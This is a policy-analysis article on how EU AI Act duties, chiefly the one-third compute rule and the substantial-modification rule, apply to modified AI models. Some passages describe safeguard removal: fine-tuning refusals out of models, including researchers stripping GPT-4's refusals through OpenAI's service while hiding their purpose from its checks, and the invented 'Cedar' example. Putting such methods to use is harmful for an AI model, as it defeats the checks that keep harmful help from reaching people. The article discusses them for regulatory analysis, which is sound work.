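# Capability triggers for fine-tuned, merged and otherwise modified AI models

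## What a modified model is and what makes a legal duty apply

A modified AI model is one made by altering the weights of one or more existing models. The existing model is the base model, and the modified model is a derivative of it. The company or person that first put the base model on the market is the original provider. Anyone else who alters it, unless acting for the original provider, is a downstream modifier. A software firm that downloads a general chatbot model and trains it further on medical notes is a downstream modifier, and so is a student who does much the same at home.

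Laws on AI mostly attach their duties to a provider, which in EU law means whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The main example is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, to supply documentation to certain users. Providers of systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, must also evaluate them and keep them secure. These duties are simple to assign when one company trains and sells a model, but hard to assign when a second company changes the model and publishes the result, because the change may be trivial or may produce something the first company never tested.

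### Weights and training compute

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. A program gives the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words.

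All that nudging takes arithmetic, and the total is the model's training compute. Developers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb for ordinary language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training text

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from two operations per weight to predict the next token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it later on another 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the original amount. Much of the legal difficulty arises because such a small fraction of the computation can greatly change what the model does.

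### Ways of altering a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or with new rewards. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training a low-rank adapter takes less compute because the modifier freezes the base model and trains only a small add-on. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. To adapt that table, the modifier trains two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a table of the same shape as the original, and the software adds the two together. The thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the original. People often publish the adapter alone, as a small file that doesn't work without the base model, which makes it harder to apply a law about placing models on the market.

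Fine-tuning also varies in what the modifier trains on. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the common kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier supplies questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning needs no answers. The model attempts a task many times, a human judge or a checking program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A distilled model can therefore get its starting weights from one company's model and its training answers from another's.

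Merging combines the weights of several models into one with little or no new training, so it adds almost no training compute. The simplest method is to average the weights, so a weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another becomes 0.4 in the merged model. The models need matching layouts, so they are usually derived from the same base model.

People use all of these methods to add ability, and they usually succeed, at least in the area the modifier cares about. The remaining methods tend to reduce ability. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model can fit on a laptop. At 16 bits per weight the 70-billion-weight model fills 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits it fills 35. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge that all three most likely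 degrade a model's performance and may narrow the range of tasks it can do.

Other changes can improve results without altering the weights. These include a better prompt (the text that a user or a company feeds to the model), tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, splits up a job and passes the pieces around. Pacchiardi and colleagues count none of these as changes to the model. They also exclude a chatbot's memory of its user, because it only changes the input. The distinction can be narrow. For example, training a model to use a browser alters the weights, but connecting a browser to a model that can already use one does not.

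Williams and colleagues also count anyone who builds scaffolding around another company's model as a downstream developer, because scaffolding can raise performance a good deal. But a rule that applies when a model's weights change does not cover a model whose weights stay the same, so any duty on someone who only adds scaffolding has to come from rules about the finished product. From here on, "modified model" always means a model whose weights have changed.

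### Added ability and lost safeguards

A derivative can be more dangerous than its base model because it has gained new abilities or because it has lost the safeguards on abilities the base model already had.

On the first, Williams and colleagues rely on a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, who asked how much extra training compute a developer would need to match the gain from each cheap improvement. Most of the improvements gave a larger gain than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and many gave a larger gain than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey is old by the standards of the field, and it covers prompting and scaffolding as well as changes to the weights, so the multiples do not describe fine-tuning alone.

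The safeguards at stake in the second case are mostly refusals. Developers train a model to turn down requests for help with, say, building a bomb, but further training can undo this because refusals are stored in the model's weights. Williams and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed refusals cheaply and kept most of the model's abilities. Another group did the same to GPT-4 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and hid the purpose from the company's checks. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can also weaken refusals by accident. Although the laboratory evidence that safeguards can be removed is good, Williams and colleagues concede that verifiable cases of a modifier causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce", and they suggest that a causal link to the modification is hard to prove.

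An invented example shows why one test cannot cover both dangers, added capability and lost refusals. A company releases Alder, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and alter). To learn what Alder can do at its best, testers train the refusals out of a private copy and give it 100 hacking exercises on a practice network. It solves 40. They also send 100 plainly criminal requests to the ordinary release, which refuses 97. Two people then modify Alder. One, who runs a security training firm, fine-tunes it on similar hacking exercises and publishes Birch, which solves 70 and still refuses 97. The other, who finds refusals annoying, trains it for an afternoon on examples of compliance and publishes Cedar, which solves 40 and refuses 3.

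A capability test flags only Birch, and a safeguard test flags only Cedar. Cedar is probably more useful to an unskilled thief today, because Birch refuses to help. But Birch is more capable, and the next person who spends an afternoon modifying it will have a model that solves 70 and refuses almost nothing.

The result also depends on how the testers work. If they had set the exercises to the ordinary release of Alder, it might well have refused most of them and scored near zero. Cedar's score of 40 would then have looked like a very large gain in ability, even though Cedar had gained none. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the same distinction in more general terms: a system's capabilities may stay the same while its propensities (what it tends to do) change, and the risk changes with them.

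### Two kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that makes a legal duty apply. A compute trigger is met when training compute passes a set amount, and a capability trigger is met when a model shows a set level of ability in tests. The AI Act uses both kinds for systemic-risk models. It presumes high-impact capabilities from cumulative training compute, and it also allows for classification on other criteria, for which the Joint Research Centre commissioned studies of capability benchmarks. For derivatives, the European Commission's one-third rule is a compute trigger. Under this indicative test, a modifier becomes a provider by using more than a third of the base model's training compute. The Act's rule on substantial modification of high-risk AI systems is neither a compute trigger nor a capability trigger, since it depends on compliance and intended purpose.

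Compute is attractive because a developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips and the hours they run, and a regulator can check the calculation. Tests come later and cost money, and their results depend on how thorough the testers are. But compute measures the effort put into a model, and what people fear is the result. The 100-million-token fine-tune described above would have to be 50,000 times bigger to pass a third of the original compute. Birch and Cedar would fall far short of that threshold.

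A capability trigger would cover Birch, but its drafters have to choose between an absolute threshold and one based on gain over the base model. An absolute threshold of 30 solved exercises would also cover Alder itself and any quantised copy of Alder that keeps most of its skill. A threshold set at a gain of 20 over the base model would cover only Birch. The absolute threshold does cover Cedar, but only because Cedar solves the same 40 exercises as Alder, and it would do so even if every refusal were intact. A legislator who worries about stripped safeguards has to write a separate rule for them, because more compute accounting or better capability tests will not detect them.

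### Who carries the duty, and how many there are

Once a trigger applies, the duty could fall on the original provider, the modifier, both or neither. The modifier is the obvious candidate because it made the change. But Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers often know little about how the base model was developed, and those who work through a company's online service never hold the weights. The original provider usually has the staff and the money, but it cannot foresee every modification and has little control once the weights are public. Assigning the duty to neither means relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law.

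Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models, lets anyone publish and download them. It held more than 3 million public models by 1 December 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of the company's autumn report. More than 170,000 models on the hub derive from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

An undated table on the hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, breaks down derivatives by the organisation whose models they are built from. The top twenty organisations had about 424,000 derivatives between them, so the total for the whole hub must be higher. Qwen accounted for 32% of the 424,000 and Google for 18%, and adding Meta and the image-model company Black Forest Labs brings the share to 68%. Black Forest Labs' 38,823 derivatives come from 17 base models, compared with 271 for Qwen's 134,553. Adapters made up 53% of the twenty organisations'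 total and quantised copies 6%. The table shows zero merges for every organisation, which must be wrong, because *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found merges among the 1.86 million models it mapped on the same site.

These counts are uncertain. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, but Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report that month, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew also depend on tags in each model's description, so a derivative is missing from the tree if its uploader leaves out the parent's name.

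Hugging Face's August figures, as quoted by Constellation Research, put new Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day. To test every one, an agency would have to finish about eight an hour, day and night, for a single model family. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a report on the same summer study by the financial news site 华尔街见闻, says that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. A regulator could reasonably start with the popular models. That would work for harms that grow with the number of users, but would do much less about a model that one determined person needs to download only once.

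Putting the duty on the original provider binds far fewer parties, but many of them are abroad. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford finding that 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had Chinese base models. For those models, a European or American regulator would have to deal with providers in China.

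Several people may also modify a model in turn. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 language model over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's model, thirteen of them quantised copies, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own. Such chains are a minority, but people do use them. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 7% of model downloads on the hub go to models altered two or more times. If five people each make a change too small to pass any threshold, the final model can still differ greatly from the original.

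## The EU's one-third rule for modified general-purpose models

According to a recital in the AI Act's preamble, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one. But the Act contains no test for when this has happened, or for when the developer becomes the new model's provider. The test comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties on such models began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has announced that it will follow the guidelines. A modifier who ignores them is therefore relying on a court to reject the Commission's interpretation.

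### Significant change and the one-third figure

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took this idea from its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which an overhaul of a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. The modifier must also place the model on the EU market. Uploading it to a public hub counts, even free of charge, but the Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so someone who fine-tunes a model for fun and posts the result may fall outside the rule.

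Because "significant" is hard to measure, the European Commission adds an indicative criterion: the modification used more than a third of the training compute of the original model. The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × weights × tokens, shows what this comes to. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights leaves their number unchanged, so it cancels:

6 × weights × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × weights × original tokens

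new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

For full fine-tuning, the one-third rule in effect sets a threshold for the amount of training text. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

The interpretation of "indicative" matters a good deal for a model like Birch, the invented hacking specialist whose score rose from 40 to 70 after a little extra training. If the test is significant change, Birch's maker could be a provider despite using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Two law firms lean towards that reading. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that factors other than compute could show a significant enough change, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats the one-third figure as a rule of thumb beside the "core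 materiality test" of significant change. The European Commission ties provider status more closely to the threshold in its FAQ on the guidelines, where modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with passing one-third.

The guidelines don't quite settle this. They also use compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. They state exceptions to that threshold in both directions, so an unusually able model below it still counts and a narrow model above it does not. The passage on modifiers states no such exceptions. Even so, the law firms' reading is better, because the operative sentence is about significant change and the compute figure only helps to apply it. In practice, the Commission would find it awkward to pursue a small modifier after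 publishing that FAQ.

### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold by the duties it triggers. It expects this much extra training to change a model significantly, so regulators and the companies that build on the model may need to know what changed, which justifies a duty to document. A modifier who uses this much compute has probably also used a great deal of data, which justifies requiring a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If the base model is a systemic-risk model, the Commission thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification changes the risk, so the modifier should assess it.

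These arguments support regulating modifications above the threshold, but they don't show that modifications below it are harmless. The Commission offers no measurements to support a third rather than a tenth or a half. The survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests a far lower threshold, if any, because so many of the gains it found were large and took little compute.

The Commission has a good argument for a relative threshold over a fixed one, as its own earlier draft shows. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, opened for comment in April 2025, set the general threshold at a third of 10²² FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²¹, whatever the size of the base model. Training a model with 70 billion weights takes about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a modifier would have reached that threshold after about 8 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion weights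 takes 6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so its modifier would have reached it only after about 560 billion. If two companies had fine-tuned these models on the same 50 billion tokens, only the one with the larger model would have become a provider.

The relative threshold removes this unfairness, but does so by being much higher. For the 70-billion-weight model, it is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 630 times the threshold in the draft.

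It also creates a smaller unfairness, because the more text the original model was trained on, the more a modifier can use before crossing the threshold. The guidelines' annex lists several unnamed models, including one with 600 million weights trained on 36 trillion tokens and one with 2.5 billion weights trained on 12 trillion. A modifier could fine-tune the smaller model on up to 12 trillion tokens, but the larger one on only 4 trillion. The Commission's claim of equal treatment therefore holds for the number of weights but not for the amount of original training data.

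### Counting the compute

A modifier needs two numbers, its own compute and the base model's. The European Commission allows any method of estimating them and describes two. One is the formula used above. The other works from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × average utilisation

In the annex, 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, at a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second and 50% utilisation, equal about 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 64 such chips running for ten days perform 8.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A modifier would need about 3.9 million chip-hours to exceed a third of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the 70-billion-weight model.

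Which compute counts depends on the kind of model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. For a systemic-risk model, or to find out whether a model is one, the modifier counts all compute that added to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 synthetic examples, keeps the best ten and trains on those, the second method includes the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. Both methods leave out safety testing and failed experiments. A modifier who distils a model need not count the compute used to train the teacher, but one who merges models to make a systemic-risk model must count the compute used to train all the weights that went into the merge.

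The annex has no explicit rule for the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. For a systemic-risk model, this compute probably counts because the attempts resemble synthetic data. For an ordinary model, a modifier could argue that only the compute for scoring the attempts and updating the weights counts. That would shrink the total considerably, since the model may write many long answers for each small update.

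The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, within 30% of the reported figure. In its April draft, the EU AI Office had presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. A 30% margin is reasonable for a single large number, but the one-third rule divides one estimate by another, which can compound the error. If a modifier reports a ratio of exactly one-third and the two estimates are off by 30% in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 18% (0.7 ÷ 1.3 × ⅓) or as high as 62% (1.3 ÷ 0.7 × ⅓). Modifiers with ratios in that range could honestly report a figure above or below one-third.

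### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a base model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP.

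The substitute can be very far from the real thing:

| Base model | Line if the modifier knows its compute | Line if the modifier doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Ordinary, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Systemic-risk, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Systemic-risk by designation, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

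For the base model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about four times as high for a modifier who knows that figure as for one who doesn't. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model therefore counts as a provider only if it doesn't know the figure, though the resulting model is the same. For the ordinary model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 63 times as high for a modifier who knows the figure.

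This gives original providers some influence over whether the rule applies to their customers. A developer can put most modifiers well below the threshold by disclosing its model's training compute, but if it keeps the figure secret, they face a lower threshold that they might reach. The Commission doesn't justify this as extra scrutiny for derivatives of models whose training compute is unknown, though a cautious drafter might have wanted it for that reason. The effect reverses for a model that the Commission has designated as a systemic risk even though it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because a modifier who doesn't know the training compute then gets the higher threshold.

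The fallback applies only to a modifier who cannot estimate the original model's training compute. Anyone can count an open-weight model's weights from its files, so usually only the number of training tokens is unknown. A modifier who can find that number in a technical report is not eligible for the fallback.

### What a modifier has to do after crossing the line

A recital in the Act limits an ordinary modifier's duties to the modification. According to the European Commission, the modifier must document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the data it used and publish a summary of that data. It does not have to document the base model. A modifier from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. The exemption for free and open-source releases removes some of these duties.

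Modifying a systemic-risk model brings much heavier duties. Once the modifier counts as the provider, the guidelines presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that it will, and include an estimate of the compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how it made the estimate. It must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. In the more explicit April draft, the EU AI Office expected the modifier to redo the risk assessment for the whole modified model, using whatever information about the original it could get. The July text omits that sentence but does not limit these particular duties.

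The one-third criterion makes a large difference in duties depend on an imprecise measurement of compute. By this criterion, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model using 32% of the original compute has no duties under these rules, while one that uses 34% has nearly all the duties of a frontier laboratory.

The modifier can contest the classification by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Arguing that safeguards make the model safe won't help, since the Commission treats safeguards as part of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that none exists. The Commission expects the level of "the most advanced models" to change as capabilities increase. Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model from several years ago might therefore easily exceed the compute threshold and still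 have a good case for release from the heavier duties.

### The original provider and the API customer

The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider's own later changes to its model. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. The Commission treats any later development by the provider, or by someone acting for it, as part of the same model, even after release. Its reason is that developers distil, quantise and merge their own models in overlapping ways, and it sees no clear way to say where one model ends and the next begins.

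The EU AI Office's April text would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or more than about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, later development by the original provider is now "never a new model", and the compute threshold for new models applies only to downstream actors.

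This benefits large developers less than it seems to. Providers must keep their documentation up to date throughout the model's life, and providers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks continuously. Providers must also keep a running total of compute. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, releases it and later adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵ and the provider has to notify the Commission. The provider does avoid having to prepare a second set of documents for the same family of models.

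It therefore matters whether the provider or an outsider modifies a model, and fine-tuning through an API makes this harder to determine. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer use a model that runs on the developer's computers. Some developers also accept training examples from customers through the API and run the fine-tuning for them. The customer chooses the data and pays, but never holds the weights. Most people would probably say that the customer modified the model. In a footnote, the European Commission leaves the question to a case-by-case assessment in which control over the weights may be an important factor.

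If control over the weights determines who made the modification, the developer modified its own model. The result would then remain part of the same model's lifecycle, and the customer would not become a provider however much compute it bought. The developer would have to cover the change in its own documentation and risk assessment. That would be sensible in cases like the removal of GPT-4's refusals by researchers using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, since OpenAI could inspect the uploaded data and switch the service off. But the footnote is tentative, and later guidance has not made it much firmer. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a digital-policy project's summary of an AI Office FAQ, reports only that obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system.

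### Modifications that add up

The one-third rule compares one modifier's compute with that of one base model, so it works badly when several companies modify a model in turn. For example, a translation company might train a base model further, using 20% of the original compute, and publish the result. A legal-software company might then train that model with another 20% of the original compute. The final model has had 40% extra training, well over a third, but each company added only 20%, or 17% for the legal-software company if its share is measured against the enlarged total. Neither is a provider on the compute criterion, and five such companies in a row could double the original compute without any of them becoming a provider.

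The case against a company is stronger when it makes both changes itself. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications by the same modifier count together. It still advises companies to keep a running total, because the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's life cycle and the Act counts compute cumulatively. That is good advice, because if a company split a large training run into slices of 30% to stay under the threshold, the Commission could fall back on the test of significant change. That test is less help with two unrelated companies, since each can truthfully say that it made only a small change to the model it received.

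The rule leaves a worse gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the Act does not presume that it is a systemic-risk model, and its provider has never had to assess systemic risks. A second company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 22% of the original and below the one-third line of 3 × 10²⁴. But the European Commission requires anyone who builds on existing weights to include the compute used to produce them when estimating a model's cumulative total. The modified model therefore totals 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

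Someone should notify the Commission, but it is not clear who. The duty falls on the provider, and a modifier who used 22% of the original model's training compute isn't a provider under the compute criterion. The original provider did not do the extra training and may never have heard of it, and its own model remains at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The EU AI Office's April draft made the modifier a systemic-risk provider if the base model was not a systemic-risk model, the modifier knew or could reasonably be expected to know the base model's training compute, and that compute plus the compute used for the modification exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed the risks in such cases. The July guidelines omit this rule, and the Commission does not explain why.

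The general test could still cover this case. Moving a model from the class that requires no risk assessment into the class that requires one looks like a significant change in systemic risk, and if it is, the modifier is a provider at 22%. A lawyer for the modifier would reply that the Commission wrote exactly this rule, put it out for comment and then left it out. Both arguments are reasonable. The simplest fix would be to restore the April condition, which was clear and would have applied to very few companies.

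Most modifications fall far below all of these thresholds, and the guidelines do not say who is responsible for these smaller changes. Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible. It advises providers to write contracts that oblige licensees to report their modifications, supply documentation and cover fines, since the Act does not require modifiers to send information to the original provider. A developer that publishes open weights under a free licence has little chance of getting any of that from the people who modify its model.

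Orrick's reading is plausible for systemic-risk models. The Commission shifts the duty to those who make large modifications because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee them, which implies that the provider's own assessment should already allow for small ones. The reading is weaker for ordinary models. Their providers have no risk assessment to extend, and the guidelines count later development as part of a model's life only if the provider or someone acting for it does the work. More likely, the base model's documentation stays accurate for the base model and nobody documents the derivative.

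Orrick also mentions an exception, drawn from the Blue Guide, for a company that sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. If this exception applied generally, the one-third rule would rarely matter, because people nearly always publish derivatives on Hugging Face under their own account name. Such a wide exception is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only through a significant change.

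### Designation by capability

The AI Act already contains a capability trigger that does not depend on compute. Under Article 51(1)(b), the European Commission may designate a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The Commission says this power covers models that may pose systemic risks even though they fall below the compute threshold. Its AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This is relevant to fine-tuning, which people often use to make a model better at working alone with software.

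According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidance on designation was new in July. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and it must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

It is harder to say whether designation could reach a modifier who is not a provider. The Commission designates a model, but the duties fall on the model's provider, so a designation needs a provider to receive it. Suppose that Birch's base model, Alder, was well short of the most advanced models and that extra training brought Birch level with them. To designate Birch, the Commission would have to show that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The same evidence would show a significant change from Alder, which would make Birch's maker a provider under the general test, whatever the compute. The Commission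 would need to make both findings, but it could base them on the same test results.

The EU rules are much harder to apply to Cedar, the version of Alder with its refusals trained out. Cedar has the same capabilities as Alder, so if Alder was not among the most advanced models, Cedar isn't either, and a designation based on capability would fail. If Alder was a systemic-risk model, Cedar's maker becomes responsible only if removing the refusals counts as a significant change in systemic risk. Common sense suggests that it does. But the Commission moves the duty to a modifier because the original provider could not reasonably foresee the change, and anyone who publishes open weights can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals. By that reasoning, the company behind Alder should have dealt with Cedar in advance.

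The Commission might instead designate a dangerous derivative and hold the original provider responsible for it. That would sit badly with the guidelines' definition of a model's life, which leaves out work by unrelated companies. Designation on its own therefore does not reach a modifier who is not a provider. It reaches one whose modification the Commission can first show to be a significant change, and in that case the real work is done by the general test. (The bar is also high, since the comparison is with the most advanced models of the day, and few derivatives of small open-weight models come close to those.)

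### Revisions and enforcement since August 2026

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update of 30 July 2026, has caused some confusion about whether the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have changed, because it dates them 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The Commission's publication page gave the date as 18 July 2025 and still showed no revision in May 2026, by which time a version from April should have appeared. Mayer Brown also describes the same 10²³ FLOP criterion as the 2025 text. The July 2026 date is exactly a year after the original and is most likely a slip, though the guidelines could have been revised after May.

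The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also matters to modifiers of systemic-risk models, because the fallback line for those who do not know the base model's compute is a third of it. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶, these modifiers could use ten times as much compute before reaching the fallback line. Mayer Brown reports no such change in its July 2026 survey, which is weak evidence that the threshold was still 10²⁵ then.

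Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July, sets out the procedure. The Commission may demand access to a model for testing, including its weights, and may require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

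According to CADE, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with companies. The Office expects these dialogues to intensify after August 2026 and plans to use its formal powers where dialogue proves insufficient. CADE mentions no case involving a modified model, but the Office could have discussed such a model with its maker without outsiders learning of it, because the dialogues need not end in a public decision.

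The Commission hardly needs its right of access for an open-weight derivative, because its testers can download the model like anyone else. But it can impose interim measures and fines only on a provider. If a test showed Cedar to be dangerous, the Commission could not impose either until it had established that Cedar's maker, or someone else, was the model's provider.

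## The EU's substantial modification rule for high-risk AI systems

The one-third rule applies to models, but most people encounter a model inside a product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The AI Act calls the product an AI system. It consists of one or more models and whatever the maker has added, such as the interface, standing instructions, filters and links to a company's records. A separate rule, which EU lawmakers took from product-safety law, covers changes to systems and does not depend on training compute.

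The rule is mainly about high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it works as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

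Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider does the assessment itself for every Annex III area except biometrics, where an outside body may have to take part. The assessment is the baseline for judging later changes.

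### What counts as substantial

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system, after it has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

It can be unclear whether a change "affects" compliance. Suppose a firm retrains its recruitment system and the error rate for applicants over fifty rises from 6% to 8%. If 8% is still acceptable, the firm could argue that the retraining did not affect compliance, because the system met the requirements both before and after. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), interprets the word more broadly. It includes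 changes that make a system meet a requirement to a different degree and so alter its risks. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page supports this reading. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, neither of which necessarily changes how well the AI performs.

The wider reading is probably right, because the firm cannot know whether 8% is acceptable until it has done the reassessment. Taken literally, though, that reading would cover nearly every retraining, so whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on what the provider foresaw or planned.

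According to CERRE, the Blue Guide lets a manufacturer reassessing a modified system skip tests on anything the modification doesn't affect. But the duty to reassess applies even if the modified system never leaves the company that uses it.

### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The recital refers to systems that adapt automatically, so a company whose engineers retrain a model by hand every quarter may fall outside the exception. It can still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change the provider planned.

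A useful plan contains limits. A lender might write that it will retrain every quarter on the latest two years of applications, using the same data fields. It might also commit to rejecting a new version if accuracy falls by more than one percentage point, or if the gap in approval rates between men and women widens by more than half a point. Retraining within those limits is a planned change, but adding applicants' social media posts or keeping a version that breaks the limits is not.

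Providers therefore have a reason to draw up the first assessment broadly. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since the breadth of the assessment determines who has to reassess later. Allowing for many changes takes more work at the start but saves the provider and its customers some work later. The weakness is that, for most Annex III systems, the same company writes the plan, judges whether it is adequate and decides whether a change fits it.

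### How someone else becomes the provider

Changes by other people come under Article 25. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a distributor, an importer, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system) or any other third party takes on the provider's duties:

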